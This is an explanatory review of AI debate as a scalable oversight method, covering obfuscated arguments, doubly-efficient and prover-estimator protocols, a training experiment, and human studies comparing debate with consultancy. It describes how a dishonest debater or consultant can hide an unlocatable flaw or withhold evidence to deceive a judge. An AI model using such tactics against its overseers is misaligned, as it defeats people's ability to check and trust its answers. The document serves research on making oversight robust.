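*F* follows from these two claims together. In formal logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if *A* is false, the first claim is false and the second is true. If *A* is true, the first claim is true and the second is false, because *F* is false. Exactly one claim is false in either case, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

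The debater can defend each claim in the same way. They support "*A*" with a new statement *B*, and "if *A*, then *F*" with a new statement *C*. Each of these also has a 50% chance of being true. The argument now has four leaves, written here with an arrow for "if … then":

1. *B* ⇒ *A*
2. (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*
3. *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)
4. (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

The first two leaves together imply *A*, and the last two imply that *F* follows from *A*. The table shows that only one leaf is false in each of the four possible cases.

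| Is *A* true? | Is the new statement true? | False leaf |
|---|---|---|
| No | *B* is true | 1 |
| No | *B* is false | 2 |
| Yes | *C* is true | 3 |
| Yes | *C* is false | 4 |

An honest debater who has to choose one of the four leaves has a 25% chance of finding the false one. Each further level doubles the number of leaves, but still only one is false. With ten levels, the chance of picking it at random is 1 in 1,024.

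If the honest debater knew whether *A* was true, they could choose the right half at once and win easily. The argument works only because it depends on statements the honest debater is unsure about.

In a real debate, conducted in ordinary language, a judge would soon lose patience with nested "if … then" statements, so a debater would need smaller claims that sound like natural parts of an explanation. The logical example doesn't show how easy such claims are to find, but the physics trees are the evidence that people can find them.

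### What a judge can still trust

Barnes and Christiano now considered it too optimistic to hope that an AI system's clever shortcuts would let debaters unpack only the parts of a very long argument that the judge needed to see. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater has the resources to verify. For debaters limited to polynomial time, this restricts debate to problems in the complexity class MA, rather than the PSPACE that Irving and colleagues had proved for perfect play.

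As Barnes explained to Filan, an honest debater who has no idea where the flaw is chooses a branch at random at every split. A coin toss would do just as well, so the second debater adds nothing. That leaves one debater who presents an argument and a checker who tests randomly chosen parts of it. This is essentially MA, named after Merlin, who supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it using random numbers.

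According to Barnes, this is fairly clear for an argument in which every part has to be true, but less clear when some parts are alternatives and only one of them has to hold. The formal proofs turned out to be "a bit of a headache", and she was not sure the team had got everything right. The claim about MA is therefore less secure than the PSPACE theorem it is meant to correct.

Under this conclusion, a judge can trust two kinds of argument: those small enough for random checks to find even a single flaw, and robust ones, which stay correct unless they contain many flaws. If a robust argument would fail only when a tenth of its steps were wrong, ten random checks would find a wrong step in a failing argument about 65% of the time, however long it was. Debate could still help people verify arguments too large for them to check alone. But Barnes and Christiano expected that such arguments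 might have to be small compared with the computation used to train an AI system, and they believed that many important decisions cannot rest on either kind of argument.

The researchers thought the limit associated with MA, though it might seem a remote concern, had caused serious trouble in the human debates. Experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more answers than they can prove to a layperson with the same confidence in a reasonable time. Their concepts make the reasoning compact, and they often trust those concepts because of experience rather than an argument from simpler principles. Spelling everything out for a layperson can produce a much longer argument with a different structure, in which the expert may no longer be able to spot a mistake.

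Barnes gave Filan an example of knowledge that debate handles badly. Suppose an AI system relies on a rule of thumb because it worked well on its training data. The system could claim that the rule worked on both the first and second halves of the data, and invite its opponent to challenge either claim. But neither system will have a record of how the rule performed on each example. The dispute has the same form as the one about the two ranges of possible factors, although neither system is deliberately hiding anything.

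*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) later described the same difficulty using two versions of a computation. The version that an AI system can judge may be short, while the version that a person can judge is too long for the system to write out. The reason for using debate is that the short version could guide the debaters through the long one. But when a debate breaks the short version into smaller and smaller problems, obfuscated arguments can appear.

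The problem also affects iterated amplification, a related method proposed by Christiano. In this method, a person splits a question into parts and passes them to an AI system, which then learns to imitate the combined result. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes parts the system can't answer. People can't always distinguish this from a good split that leads to the right answer without unpacking everything.

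Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or find some other way to trust what a system has learned from data. Later protocols such as prover-estimator debate roughly attempt the first. For the second, Barnes and Christiano thought theory and machine learning experiments would be more useful than further debates between people.

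### Objections and replies

Readers of the update asked whether judges could recognise obfuscated arguments after all. The researchers had already considered two possible signs. One is that the argument does not match how the debater came to believe the answer. This is often true of honest arguments too, because an expert who used a shortcut or an intuition has to replace it with something the judge can follow. The other is that the argument is long and depends on all its parts, but this was also true of the honest argument trees.

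One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be impossible to defend. A physicist might say that they have solved many such problems, and that one approach usually gets messy while another stays clean. The opponent can claim the opposite experience, and the judge has no way to check either claim. She also noted that the argument only has to look normal to the judge, so it doesn't help that an expert finds it odd if the expert can't explain why.

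This reply is convincing for subjects like physics, where much of an expert's judgement comes from practice, but weaker for the factoring example, where Barnes and Christiano themselves expected the honest debater to be able to explain the difference. So how serious the problem is depends partly on how many real arguments resemble each case, but nobody had measured this.

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole argument, in terms the judge can understand, before the debate begins. Each could then read and quote the other's text. The honest debater would find a contradiction or an unsupported statement, and the dishonest debater would have to point to the sentences that support it. Barnes replied that this works and was close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice. But it takes time proportional to the length of the full argument, so it does not extend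 what the judge can trust beyond MA.

The team had reached a similar conclusion from the factoring example. If there is enough computing power to check every step, a complicated debate is unnecessary. Both sides can write out their entire proof, and a system trained to imitate a human checker can go through it line by line. But this gives up the original promise that a judge could see only one path through an argument and still trust the whole, even if it was far longer than anyone could write down.

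The reader who had looked at the ball puzzle was surprised that an expert could so often hide a flaw from an equally good expert, and wondered whether physics was special. The reader also asked whether the team had shown the debates to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. Barnes answered, "Not systematically", and said she would be excited to see people do such experiments. The question about physics remained open. The puzzles are deliberately counterintuitive, and someone who has learned one way to solve them may be poor at judging another. Debaters who knew more mechanics might therefore have found the mistakes, but they could probably also have hidden them better.

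Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, was also undecided. In the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021), he accepted that the problem was real and affected iterated amplification too, but was not sure it would matter in practice. He thought techniques for making AI systems robust might solve it, but did not say how, and described himself as very confused about how the two interact.

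Barnes told Filan she would like someone to test whether obfuscated arguments exist and whether people really cannot tell them from honest ones. A simple version would give experts a mixture of honest and dishonest trees and ask them to sort the two and mark the flaws. If the experts did well, this would cast doubt on the physics trees in particular. But Barnes warned that failing to find obfuscated arguments among people might not be very reassuring, because people do not usually think this way and may be bad at inventing such arguments, while AI systems trained to win debates could become very good at it.

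## Can changed rules overcome hidden flaws in long arguments?

Barnes and Christiano suggested limiting debate to arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws. Theorists followed this suggestion and proposed two new sets of rules between 2023 and 2025. Both stop obfuscated arguments from winning, but they also exclude some true answers that the debaters know but cannot defend in the required form.

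### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind, drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge can both do their part in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater may still compute for as long as they like.

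Suppose an AI system needs *T* steps to solve a problem without having to convince anyone. Some steps are ordinary calculations, and others are questions of human judgement whose answers the system predicts. The first debater writes out all the steps, and the judge checks only the one that the second debater disputes. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, which for a million steps is about 20 times *T*. The number of human judgements stays the same as *T* grows.

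An obfuscated argument fails under these rules because the opponent can go through every step, and both debaters know how to judge each one. However, the first debater has to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could follow, so the result covers only problems where a person with enough patience could have checked the whole argument. If the debater also has to come up with the solution, such as a plan and its justification, this gives a version of MA in which the checker can consult human judgement. Barnes and Christiano had expected debate to handle about this range of problems.

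Many steps have no single correct answer because people would judge them differently. In the three researchers' example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, the first debater leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If the second debater disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see such a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

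Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so the proof requires that if every estimate is off by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most *K* times that amount. An average over many people's answers easily meets this condition, but a test of whether an odd number of people said yes does not, because a single changed answer reverses the result.

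The number of judgements grows with *K*², so the method saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. Even when *K* is 1, settling one disputed estimate takes about 20 million human judgements with the figures in the published protocol. The researchers chose these figures to make the proof work, and a practical version could probably use far fewer judgements, but the theorem does not show how few.

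The 2023 paper justified having two debaters by pointing out that the best-known theorems about a single prover fail once a computation can use human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops doubly-efficient protocols with one prover for such computations. An opponent may therefore not always be necessary for arguments that someone can write out in full.

### Why shortcuts bring the problem back

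In 2024, the researchers who developed the doubly-efficient protocol extended their model to questions whose full argument is too long to write out. Recursion was meant to handle such questions by using an AI system's shortcut to guide the debate, so that the debaters spell out only the disputed parts.

Suppose the shortcut has 1,000 steps and each takes 1,000 human-sized steps to explain. The full argument then has a million steps. With recursion, the first debater writes out the shortcut, the second disputes one step, and the first expands only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. With five such levels, the debaters write 5,000 steps instead of 10¹⁵.

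This works if both debaters can tell whether each step of the shortcut is correct. But the first debater can also include steps whose answers neither of them knows, and claim to know them. If one of 1,000 such answers is wrong, the opponent may have to expand all 1,000 to find it, which brings the debate back to a million steps. The claims that a huge number has no prime factor in a given range are steps of this kind.

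The researchers considered letting the opponent test whether the first debater can answer such questions. In the factoring case, the opponent could multiply two secret primes and give the product to a fresh copy of the first debater. Since the opponent knows the factors, they could show that the copy cannot tell which range contains a factor. But the test number must look like the original, or the copy will recognise the test and admit that it doesn't know. For some problems, such as certain puzzles built from cryptographic functions, nobody can efficiently create a test question together with its answer. The researchers found no general conditions under which the idea works.

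### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks the argument into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and the prover then has to show that an estimate is wrong.

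They compare this to reviewing computer code. A reviewer may be fairly sure that a long, tangled program contains bugs without being able to point to one. The reviewer can still give low odds that the program works and ask the programmer for tests. If the programmer doesn't know where the bugs are either, they cannot show that these odds are unreasonable.

In the version of July 2026, a debate runs as follows.

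1. The prover says whether the original claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. The prover receives a small starting reward that is larger on average the more the two agree.
2. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
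4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each sub-claim as true or false. The judge's side works out whether the current claim would then be true, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability.
5. The prover gains points if the earlier probability was off in the predicted direction, and loses points if it was off in the other. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.
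6. The prover chooses one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim in the next round. The points at stake grow from round to round.
7. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the claim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

The estimator never has to guess which claim to attack, because the prover chooses. Suppose a false conclusion rests on twelve steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of zero and says that one of the steps is false, with a 1/12 chance for each. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them.

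The prover can still pick a step and say that the estimator's estimate of 11/12 is too low. If the judge checks the step, it is true eleven times out of twelve, and the prover gains 1/12 of a point. Otherwise the prover loses 11/12 of a point, so its average gain is zero. The estimator has therefore defended the correct answer without knowing which step is false.

### Which arguments are stable

An honest prover can face the same estimates when all twelve steps and the conclusion are true. A dishonest estimator can still claim that the conclusion is false because one of the steps must be false, and give each step a 1/12 chance of being the false one. The prover knows that every step is true, but whichever one they choose, the estimate is off by only 1/12. The prover gains that much each time, but the gain shrinks quickly when the argument has several levels.

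Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means that errors in the sub-claims affect the conclusion less. The condition must hold even if the errors are correlated, as they are when exactly one of twelve steps is false.

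Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. If there are twelve studies, eight find the drug effective. To deny the majority, an estimator has to claim that at least two of those eight are wrong. If they spread this doubt evenly, they give each of the eight a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the prover can pick any of them to show an error of 1/4. The table compares this with an argument whose twelve steps must all be true.

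| | All twelve steps must be true | Most of twelve studies must be in favour, and eight are |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-claims that must be false to overturn the conclusion | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest error the estimator can get away with on each | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Value of ρ | 12 | 4 |
| Rough number of debates needed with five levels, ρ⁵ | 248,832 | 1,024 |

The last row matters because developers have to train the debaters. The difference in reward between honest and dishonest debaters shrinks by a factor of ρ with every level, so the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ to the power of the number of levels. An argument with twelve branches at each of five levels also has 248,832 claims at the bottom. If all of them must be true, the debates take about as much work as checking every claim.

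Breaking the argument down differently doesn't solve this. If a proof of 1,024 steps is split in half ten times, each split has a ρ of 2, and these multiply to 2¹⁰, which is again 1,024. A long argument that depends on one step nobody can locate fails the condition for any useful value of ρ. A sound argument with the same structure also fails, because the estimator can cast the same doubt on both.

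### What the theorem proves

The main theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness, which correspond to the two ways a proof system can fail. Completeness means that a prover who defends a true answer can win, and soundness means that a prover who defends a false one cannot. A judge who rejected every argument would satisfy soundness but not completeness.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a completeness result, which guarantees an honest prover a minimum reward on average, even if the estimator has unlimited computing power. The guarantee requires that the prover's argument be stable and that the prover know the correct answer to every sub-claim that comes up. An estimator who starts with wrong probabilities either keeps giving them until the human judge's verdict exposes the error, or switches to correct ones earlier and contradicts their previous estimate. Because the stakes grow,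 the prover's gain at that point outweighs all earlier losses.

Soundness holds without either condition. For any strategy the prover uses, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to the minimum an honest prover earns, multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover who is right 60% of the time can expect little more than 60% of that minimum. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the truth, which doesn't require solving the sub-claims.

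This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, though the theorem limits how much more. The limit rises steeply with the number of sub-claims per round because one of its factors is 8 to the power of that number, which is 512 for three sub-claims but about 69 billion for twelve. The twelve studies would therefore have to be grouped so that each round has fewer sub-claims.

The proof also shows only that a good estimator of moderate size exists. It builds one by gradually correcting wrong probabilities, but each correction requires the true answers, so nobody could carry out the procedure on a hard question. Training would have to find the estimator instead. The guarantee also holds only on average over many debates, so a judge may still get a particular question wrong.

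The first version of the theorem, from June 2025, contained an error that arose from the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the project, found and corrected it. The original definition used the probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it, while the new one uses each sub-claim's overall probability.

### How much does this change?

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which presented the first version to other safety researchers, left open whether most questions have stable arguments. It reported that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the argument. In that case, a majority vote among the pieces of evidence can correct individual errors. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent, and it is unclear whether a human judge could tell. The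 revised paper omits this result.

Barnes replied that the technical work impressed her but should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading, because it implies that the method avoids obfuscation. She expected the title to change, but the 2026 revision still uses it. Irving agreed with her comment.

Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving on debate at the AI Security Institute, asked Barnes why she saw so little reason to update. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, but that most people familiar with the problem probably had not, and that the result should be significant for them. He also asked whether she thought the estimator required too many resources to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always considered it a completeness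 problem. She said the difficulty in 2020 was telling good long arguments from bad ones, since a judge could always have achieved soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020.

They disagreed more about what people had believed before the theorem than about the theorem itself. Unlike the 2019 rules, the new rules stop a dishonest debater from forcing a draw with an obfuscated argument. They also still let a judge accept large arguments that are stable, which is more than a judge would get by ignoring all suspicious arguments. But Barnes is right that the protocol does little for experts whose answers take a long chain of reasoning to explain.

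She also pointed out that the 2025 condition excluded every argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The 2026 definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, which allows short chains of steps but leaves long ones as demanding as before. The honest physics arguments of 2020 would therefore probably do badly under either version. Barnes thought the honest debaters might have chosen the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. For the floating ice, one line might start from the weight of the displaced water and another from an experiment in a kitchen bowl.

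Pfau proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue over whether it uses another specified theorem. The judge would not see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from what is natural or usual in the field. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in this setting.

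Barnes still saw two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might turn out to be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. Or a better protocol might let judges tell when debaters understand a subject well enough to quickly find the branch containing any flaw. A judge could then trust even a long and unstable argument. In the factoring example, debaters could quickly find a flaw in the proof about the primality test, which mathematicians can check using familiar concepts, but not in the claims about ranges of factors.

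Other readers questioned the assumptions. One asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same knowledge and methods, such as copies of one AI system, and that the result would not hold against a much stronger prover. Two people with different physics training would not meet this assumption. Another reader worried that a prover could exploit a consistent bias in human judgement. The estimator would then lose points by contradicting either the judge or their own earlier estimates. Irving called this a big issue that needed more work.

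### The first attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train two language models to play the prover and the estimator. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. In place of a human judge, two commercial language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the claims at the bottom several times and took a majority vote.

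The debaters were small Llama models, at first with one billion parameters and later with three and eight billion. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers, and updated the prover after every fifth batch. The main experiment ran for up to 100 rounds of training.

Neither model learned its task. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% with no clear upward trend, and its errors varied almost as much as without training. The prover hardly changed its behaviour, and its average reward remained mostly negative. Larger models did no better, and training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave most of them a probability near 50% even though it had the text.

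Guan and Hou conclude that models trained by small adjustments don't necessarily learn honesty from rules that reward it in theory. They consider the failure structural rather than an effect of scale, but the first limitation they list is the size of the models. If a prover can't write relevant sub-claims, an estimator has little to learn from under any rules. Their debates were also short and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment shows that training can fail well before obfuscation becomes an issue, but Guan and Hou say it does not refute the theory.

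Nobody appears to have tested either protocol with human debaters. Irving wrote in 2025 that he hoped for more experiments with people, and for question sets designed to elicit obfuscated arguments, because the studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. A version of prover-estimator debate for people would need little new material. The 2020 rules already required debaters to give probabilities that depended on earlier answers, and the dishonest physics trees could be the first arguments an estimator judges.

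## Did debate raise judges' accuracy when it was measured against a baseline?

OpenAI's researchers published no figures on how often their judges were right. A group at New York University began to measure this in 2022. In three studies, people who knew a story argued over a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between two answers. The group compared these judges' accuracy with that of judges who had a different kind of help. In both 2022 studies, the arguments made no measurable difference. In the 2023 study, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of conversations with a single expert.

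### Questions about a whole story

All three studies took their questions from QuALITY, the set that Guan and Hou later used to train AI debaters. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most of whom had a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. The writers read texts of up to 6,000 words, mostly science fiction stories, and wrote ten questions per text, each with four possible answers.

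Two groups of readers then tried every question. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. Three or five others read the whole text first and had no time limit. A question counted as hard if most of the untimed readers agreed on an answer and most of the timed readers got it wrong. About half of the 6,737 questions were hard by this definition.

Such questions meet several of the criteria that Irving and Askell listed. The researchers know the right answer, some wrong answers fool people who skim, and the text is far too long to quote in a debate. But careful readers don't always agree with the official answer. When Pang and colleagues had new people read some of the texts in full, the majority picked the official answer to 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones. Readers also judged that a hard question took a third of the text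 or more to answer in only about a quarter of their ratings, so a few good quotations may often be enough.

### One argument for each answer

In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues kept two answers to each question, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. They hired 14 writers, who read the texts and defended one of the two answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three snippets of the text as evidence. Writers earned $0.10 each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and $0.50 each time a judge chose a wrong one, because a wrong answer is harder to defend.

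The judges were 194 online crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the full text. Some saw only the text, some also saw the snippets from both sides, and some saw the snippets and the arguments. Clicking a snippet took them to its place in the text.

Judges were least accurate with the text alone and most accurate with the text and snippets, and adding arguments did not improve their accuracy further. Depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the text alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with snippets, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with snippets and arguments.

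The snippets helped the judges when selected by two opposing writers, each trying to win, but the writers' arguments about them did not. In a survey afterwards, judges who said they read the snippets had been more accurate than those who didn't, but there was no such difference for reading the arguments. Of the 91 people who answered, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, some from the start and others after finding them misleading. Ignoring them was reasonable, since a judge could check a snippet in the story with one click but had no quick way to check an argument.

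The judges may also have read too fast. Two full-length arguments with the usual number of snippets can exceed 2,000 characters, which takes most people about a minute and a half to read. Half of the judges who saw arguments answered within 57 seconds. However, when Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with an earlier group, the extra time hardly helped, and it helped the judges who saw arguments least. The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because the two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's case.

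### Adding a reply

Parrish and colleagues tested this suspicion in the two-turn study by hiring new writers to answer the existing arguments. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some people. The correct answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer was that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The new writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

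The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, hiring 32 freelancers and keeping the 16 who did best in a pilot. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgement. All of them saw the text and the snippets, and in half of the conditions they also saw the arguments. They gave one judgement after the first arguments and another after the replies, using a slider that also let them abstain. At first, the payments made it worthwhile to answer if they were at least 60% sure. The researchers raised this threshold to 75% because the judges were overconfident and several said they did not like to seem indecisive.

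The table shows the second judgements. The last column leaves out abstentions.

| Payment and help | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when the judge answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| 60% threshold, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| 75% threshold, no arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| 75% threshold, arguments and replies | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

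None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The replies alone also had little effect on accuracy. At the lower threshold, judges with arguments were right 72.8% of the time before reading the replies and 72.2% afterwards.

Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. Team members read four of the stories and gave the arguments about them an average rating above 7 out of 10, and 85% to 90% of the replies clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer. But the raters noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were matters of interpretation, and both answers could be defended. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate did not help with reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical tasks.

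### Live debates

For the 2023 study, Michael and colleagues replaced the written arguments with live debates and hid the story from the judge. They used only hard questions about science fiction stories, excluding any that careful readers thought could be answered from one or two sentences. Their 19 participants were the 12 student debaters, six members of the research team and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. Everyone both debated and judged, but no one judged two questions about the same story.

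Each debate began with the judge stating how likely each answer seemed. In 97% of debates, the judge gave each answer a probability between 35% and 65%. Both debaters then wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. They then took turns with the judge, who could ask questions, request evidence and say what would be convincing. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. It also showed the two speeches only once both were ready, because liars often took longer to write theirs.

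The judge updated the probabilities after every round, where both debaters could see them, and decided when to stop. A judge who asked for enough quotations would eventually have read the whole story, so the researchers charged for each extra round. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This is the logarithmic score that Barnes and Christiano had proposed for debaters, with a different base and a small penalty for length.

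Suppose a judge continues twice and ends 90% sure of an answer. If the answer is right, the score is log₂(0.9) − 0.1, or about −0.25. If it is wrong, the judge gave the correct answer only 10%, and the score is log₂(0.1) − 0.1, or about −3.42. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1 whichever answer is right.

The penalty is small enough that a judge gains from another round if it raises their well-calibrated confidence from just 90% to 92%. Their expected score before the penalty rises from −0.47 to −0.40, which outweighs the 0.05 penalty for the round. Debaters scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave to their own answer. They had no penalty for length, because it would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly. Scores did not affect pay, but the team ranked everyone on leaderboards.

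### The consultancy baseline

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy to find out what the second debater adds. In consultancy, a single expert defends one of the two answers, and that answer is correct half of the time. The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending but not whether it is correct. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so that the judge received the same amount of text in both settings.

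The researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's ratings of its answers. An AI assistant would not normally defend a wrong answer half of the time, but this makes the comparison even because a judge who learns nothing will be right 50% of the time in both debate and consultancy.

The team ran one question in all four settings and chose it as a good illustration of the difference. In the story *The Cool War*, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The correct explanation is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

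In the debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the first round, the judge was 70% sure of the wrong answer. The honest debater then explained that this conversation takes place before the Cubans are arrested, and quoted a passage in which Pashkov, having taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. The judge noted that the dishonest debater had contested none of this, and ended the debate 99% sure of the correct answer.

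In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer and kept returning to the line about a disturbance. The judge asked what someone on the other side would say. The consultant mentioned the arrest but called it a "tough sell", and never revealed that Pashkov had planted the invoice. The judge asked for the beginning of the story, then the end, then Pashkov's thoughts. After 11 rounds, the judge suspected the consultant might be hiding something, but still chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

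### What the judges got right

The table gives the results for all 413 sessions, including those in which OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human experts. The judges were human in every session. Calibration error is the average gap between the judges' confidence and their accuracy, so lower is better.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
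| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

If human debate and human consultancy worked equally well, a difference this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). This is just below the usual 5% threshold, and with so few sessions the true advantage could be much smaller or larger than ten points.

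Judges could not reach perfect accuracy because some official answers were doubtful. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of the answers to estimate that a judge could be right about 92.5% of the time at best. Debate brought judges who had seen 3.5% of a story to within 8.5 points of this estimate. Judges differed a good deal in skill. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time.

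Most of the judges' errors in consultancy came from dishonest consultants, who deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges did only a little better than chance with them. If half of the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones, since accuracy across the two groups averaged 74%.

Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies, and the judges needed only 61% as much quoted evidence. Consultants quoted more per round than debaters. The researchers' explanation is that nobody has a reason to believe a consultant's unsupported claim, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility if the opponent can't refute it. Debate is meant to save effort in this way, and the judge's last comment on *The Cool War* is an example.

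The judges look worse when measured by score than by accuracy. Tossing a coin at the very beginning scores −1, which is better than the average judge's score in every setting except human debate. In human consultancy, the average score was −1.24. The length penalty accounts for about 0.2 of that, and the rest comes from confident mistakes, which the logarithmic scoring penalizes heavily. In debates, judges who were less than 90% confident were too cautious. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in every setting, and even in human debates those who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. This would matter if people relied on debate for important decisions, because they would act on the verdicts judges were most confident in.

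### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 was a weak debater that quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted was text it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people. In the debate about *The Cool War*, both copies of GPT-4 kept citing the same line about a disturbance to support opposite conclusions. The judge called the exchange "circular" and stopped with 65% confidence in the correct answer.

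GPT-4 was even worse at misleading judges. When it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the correct one. Judges learned to ask it for a summary of the story or for evidence on the other side, and its replies often revealed that it was defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues think this may be partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest.

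They also generalize from the comparison between GPT-4 and skilled people. With skilled people, accuracy was higher in debates (84% versus 78%) but lower in consultancies (74% versus 80%). If this pattern held for still more capable experts, debate would become more useful as consultancy became more dangerous. But neither difference was statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than their skill at arguing. If a model lies badly because of its training, its results are weak evidence of what happens as debaters of the same kind improve. Later studies with AI debaters tested this more directly.

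### Why judges made mistakes

The researchers read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge was wrong and noted the causes. Many of the mistakes had more than one cause. The table lists the most common causes.

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest expert did not use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest expert | 38% | 20% |
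| The dishonest expert appealed to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The experts did not respond to each other | 21% | 0% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Many of the mistakes in debates look avoidable. In a third of the mistakes, the judge stopped after one round or right after switching to the other answer, before either debater could object. In a debate about the story *The Avenger*, for example, the judge read the two opening statements, found one weak, and ended the debate with 70% confidence in the wrong answer. Requiring another round in such cases would be easy.

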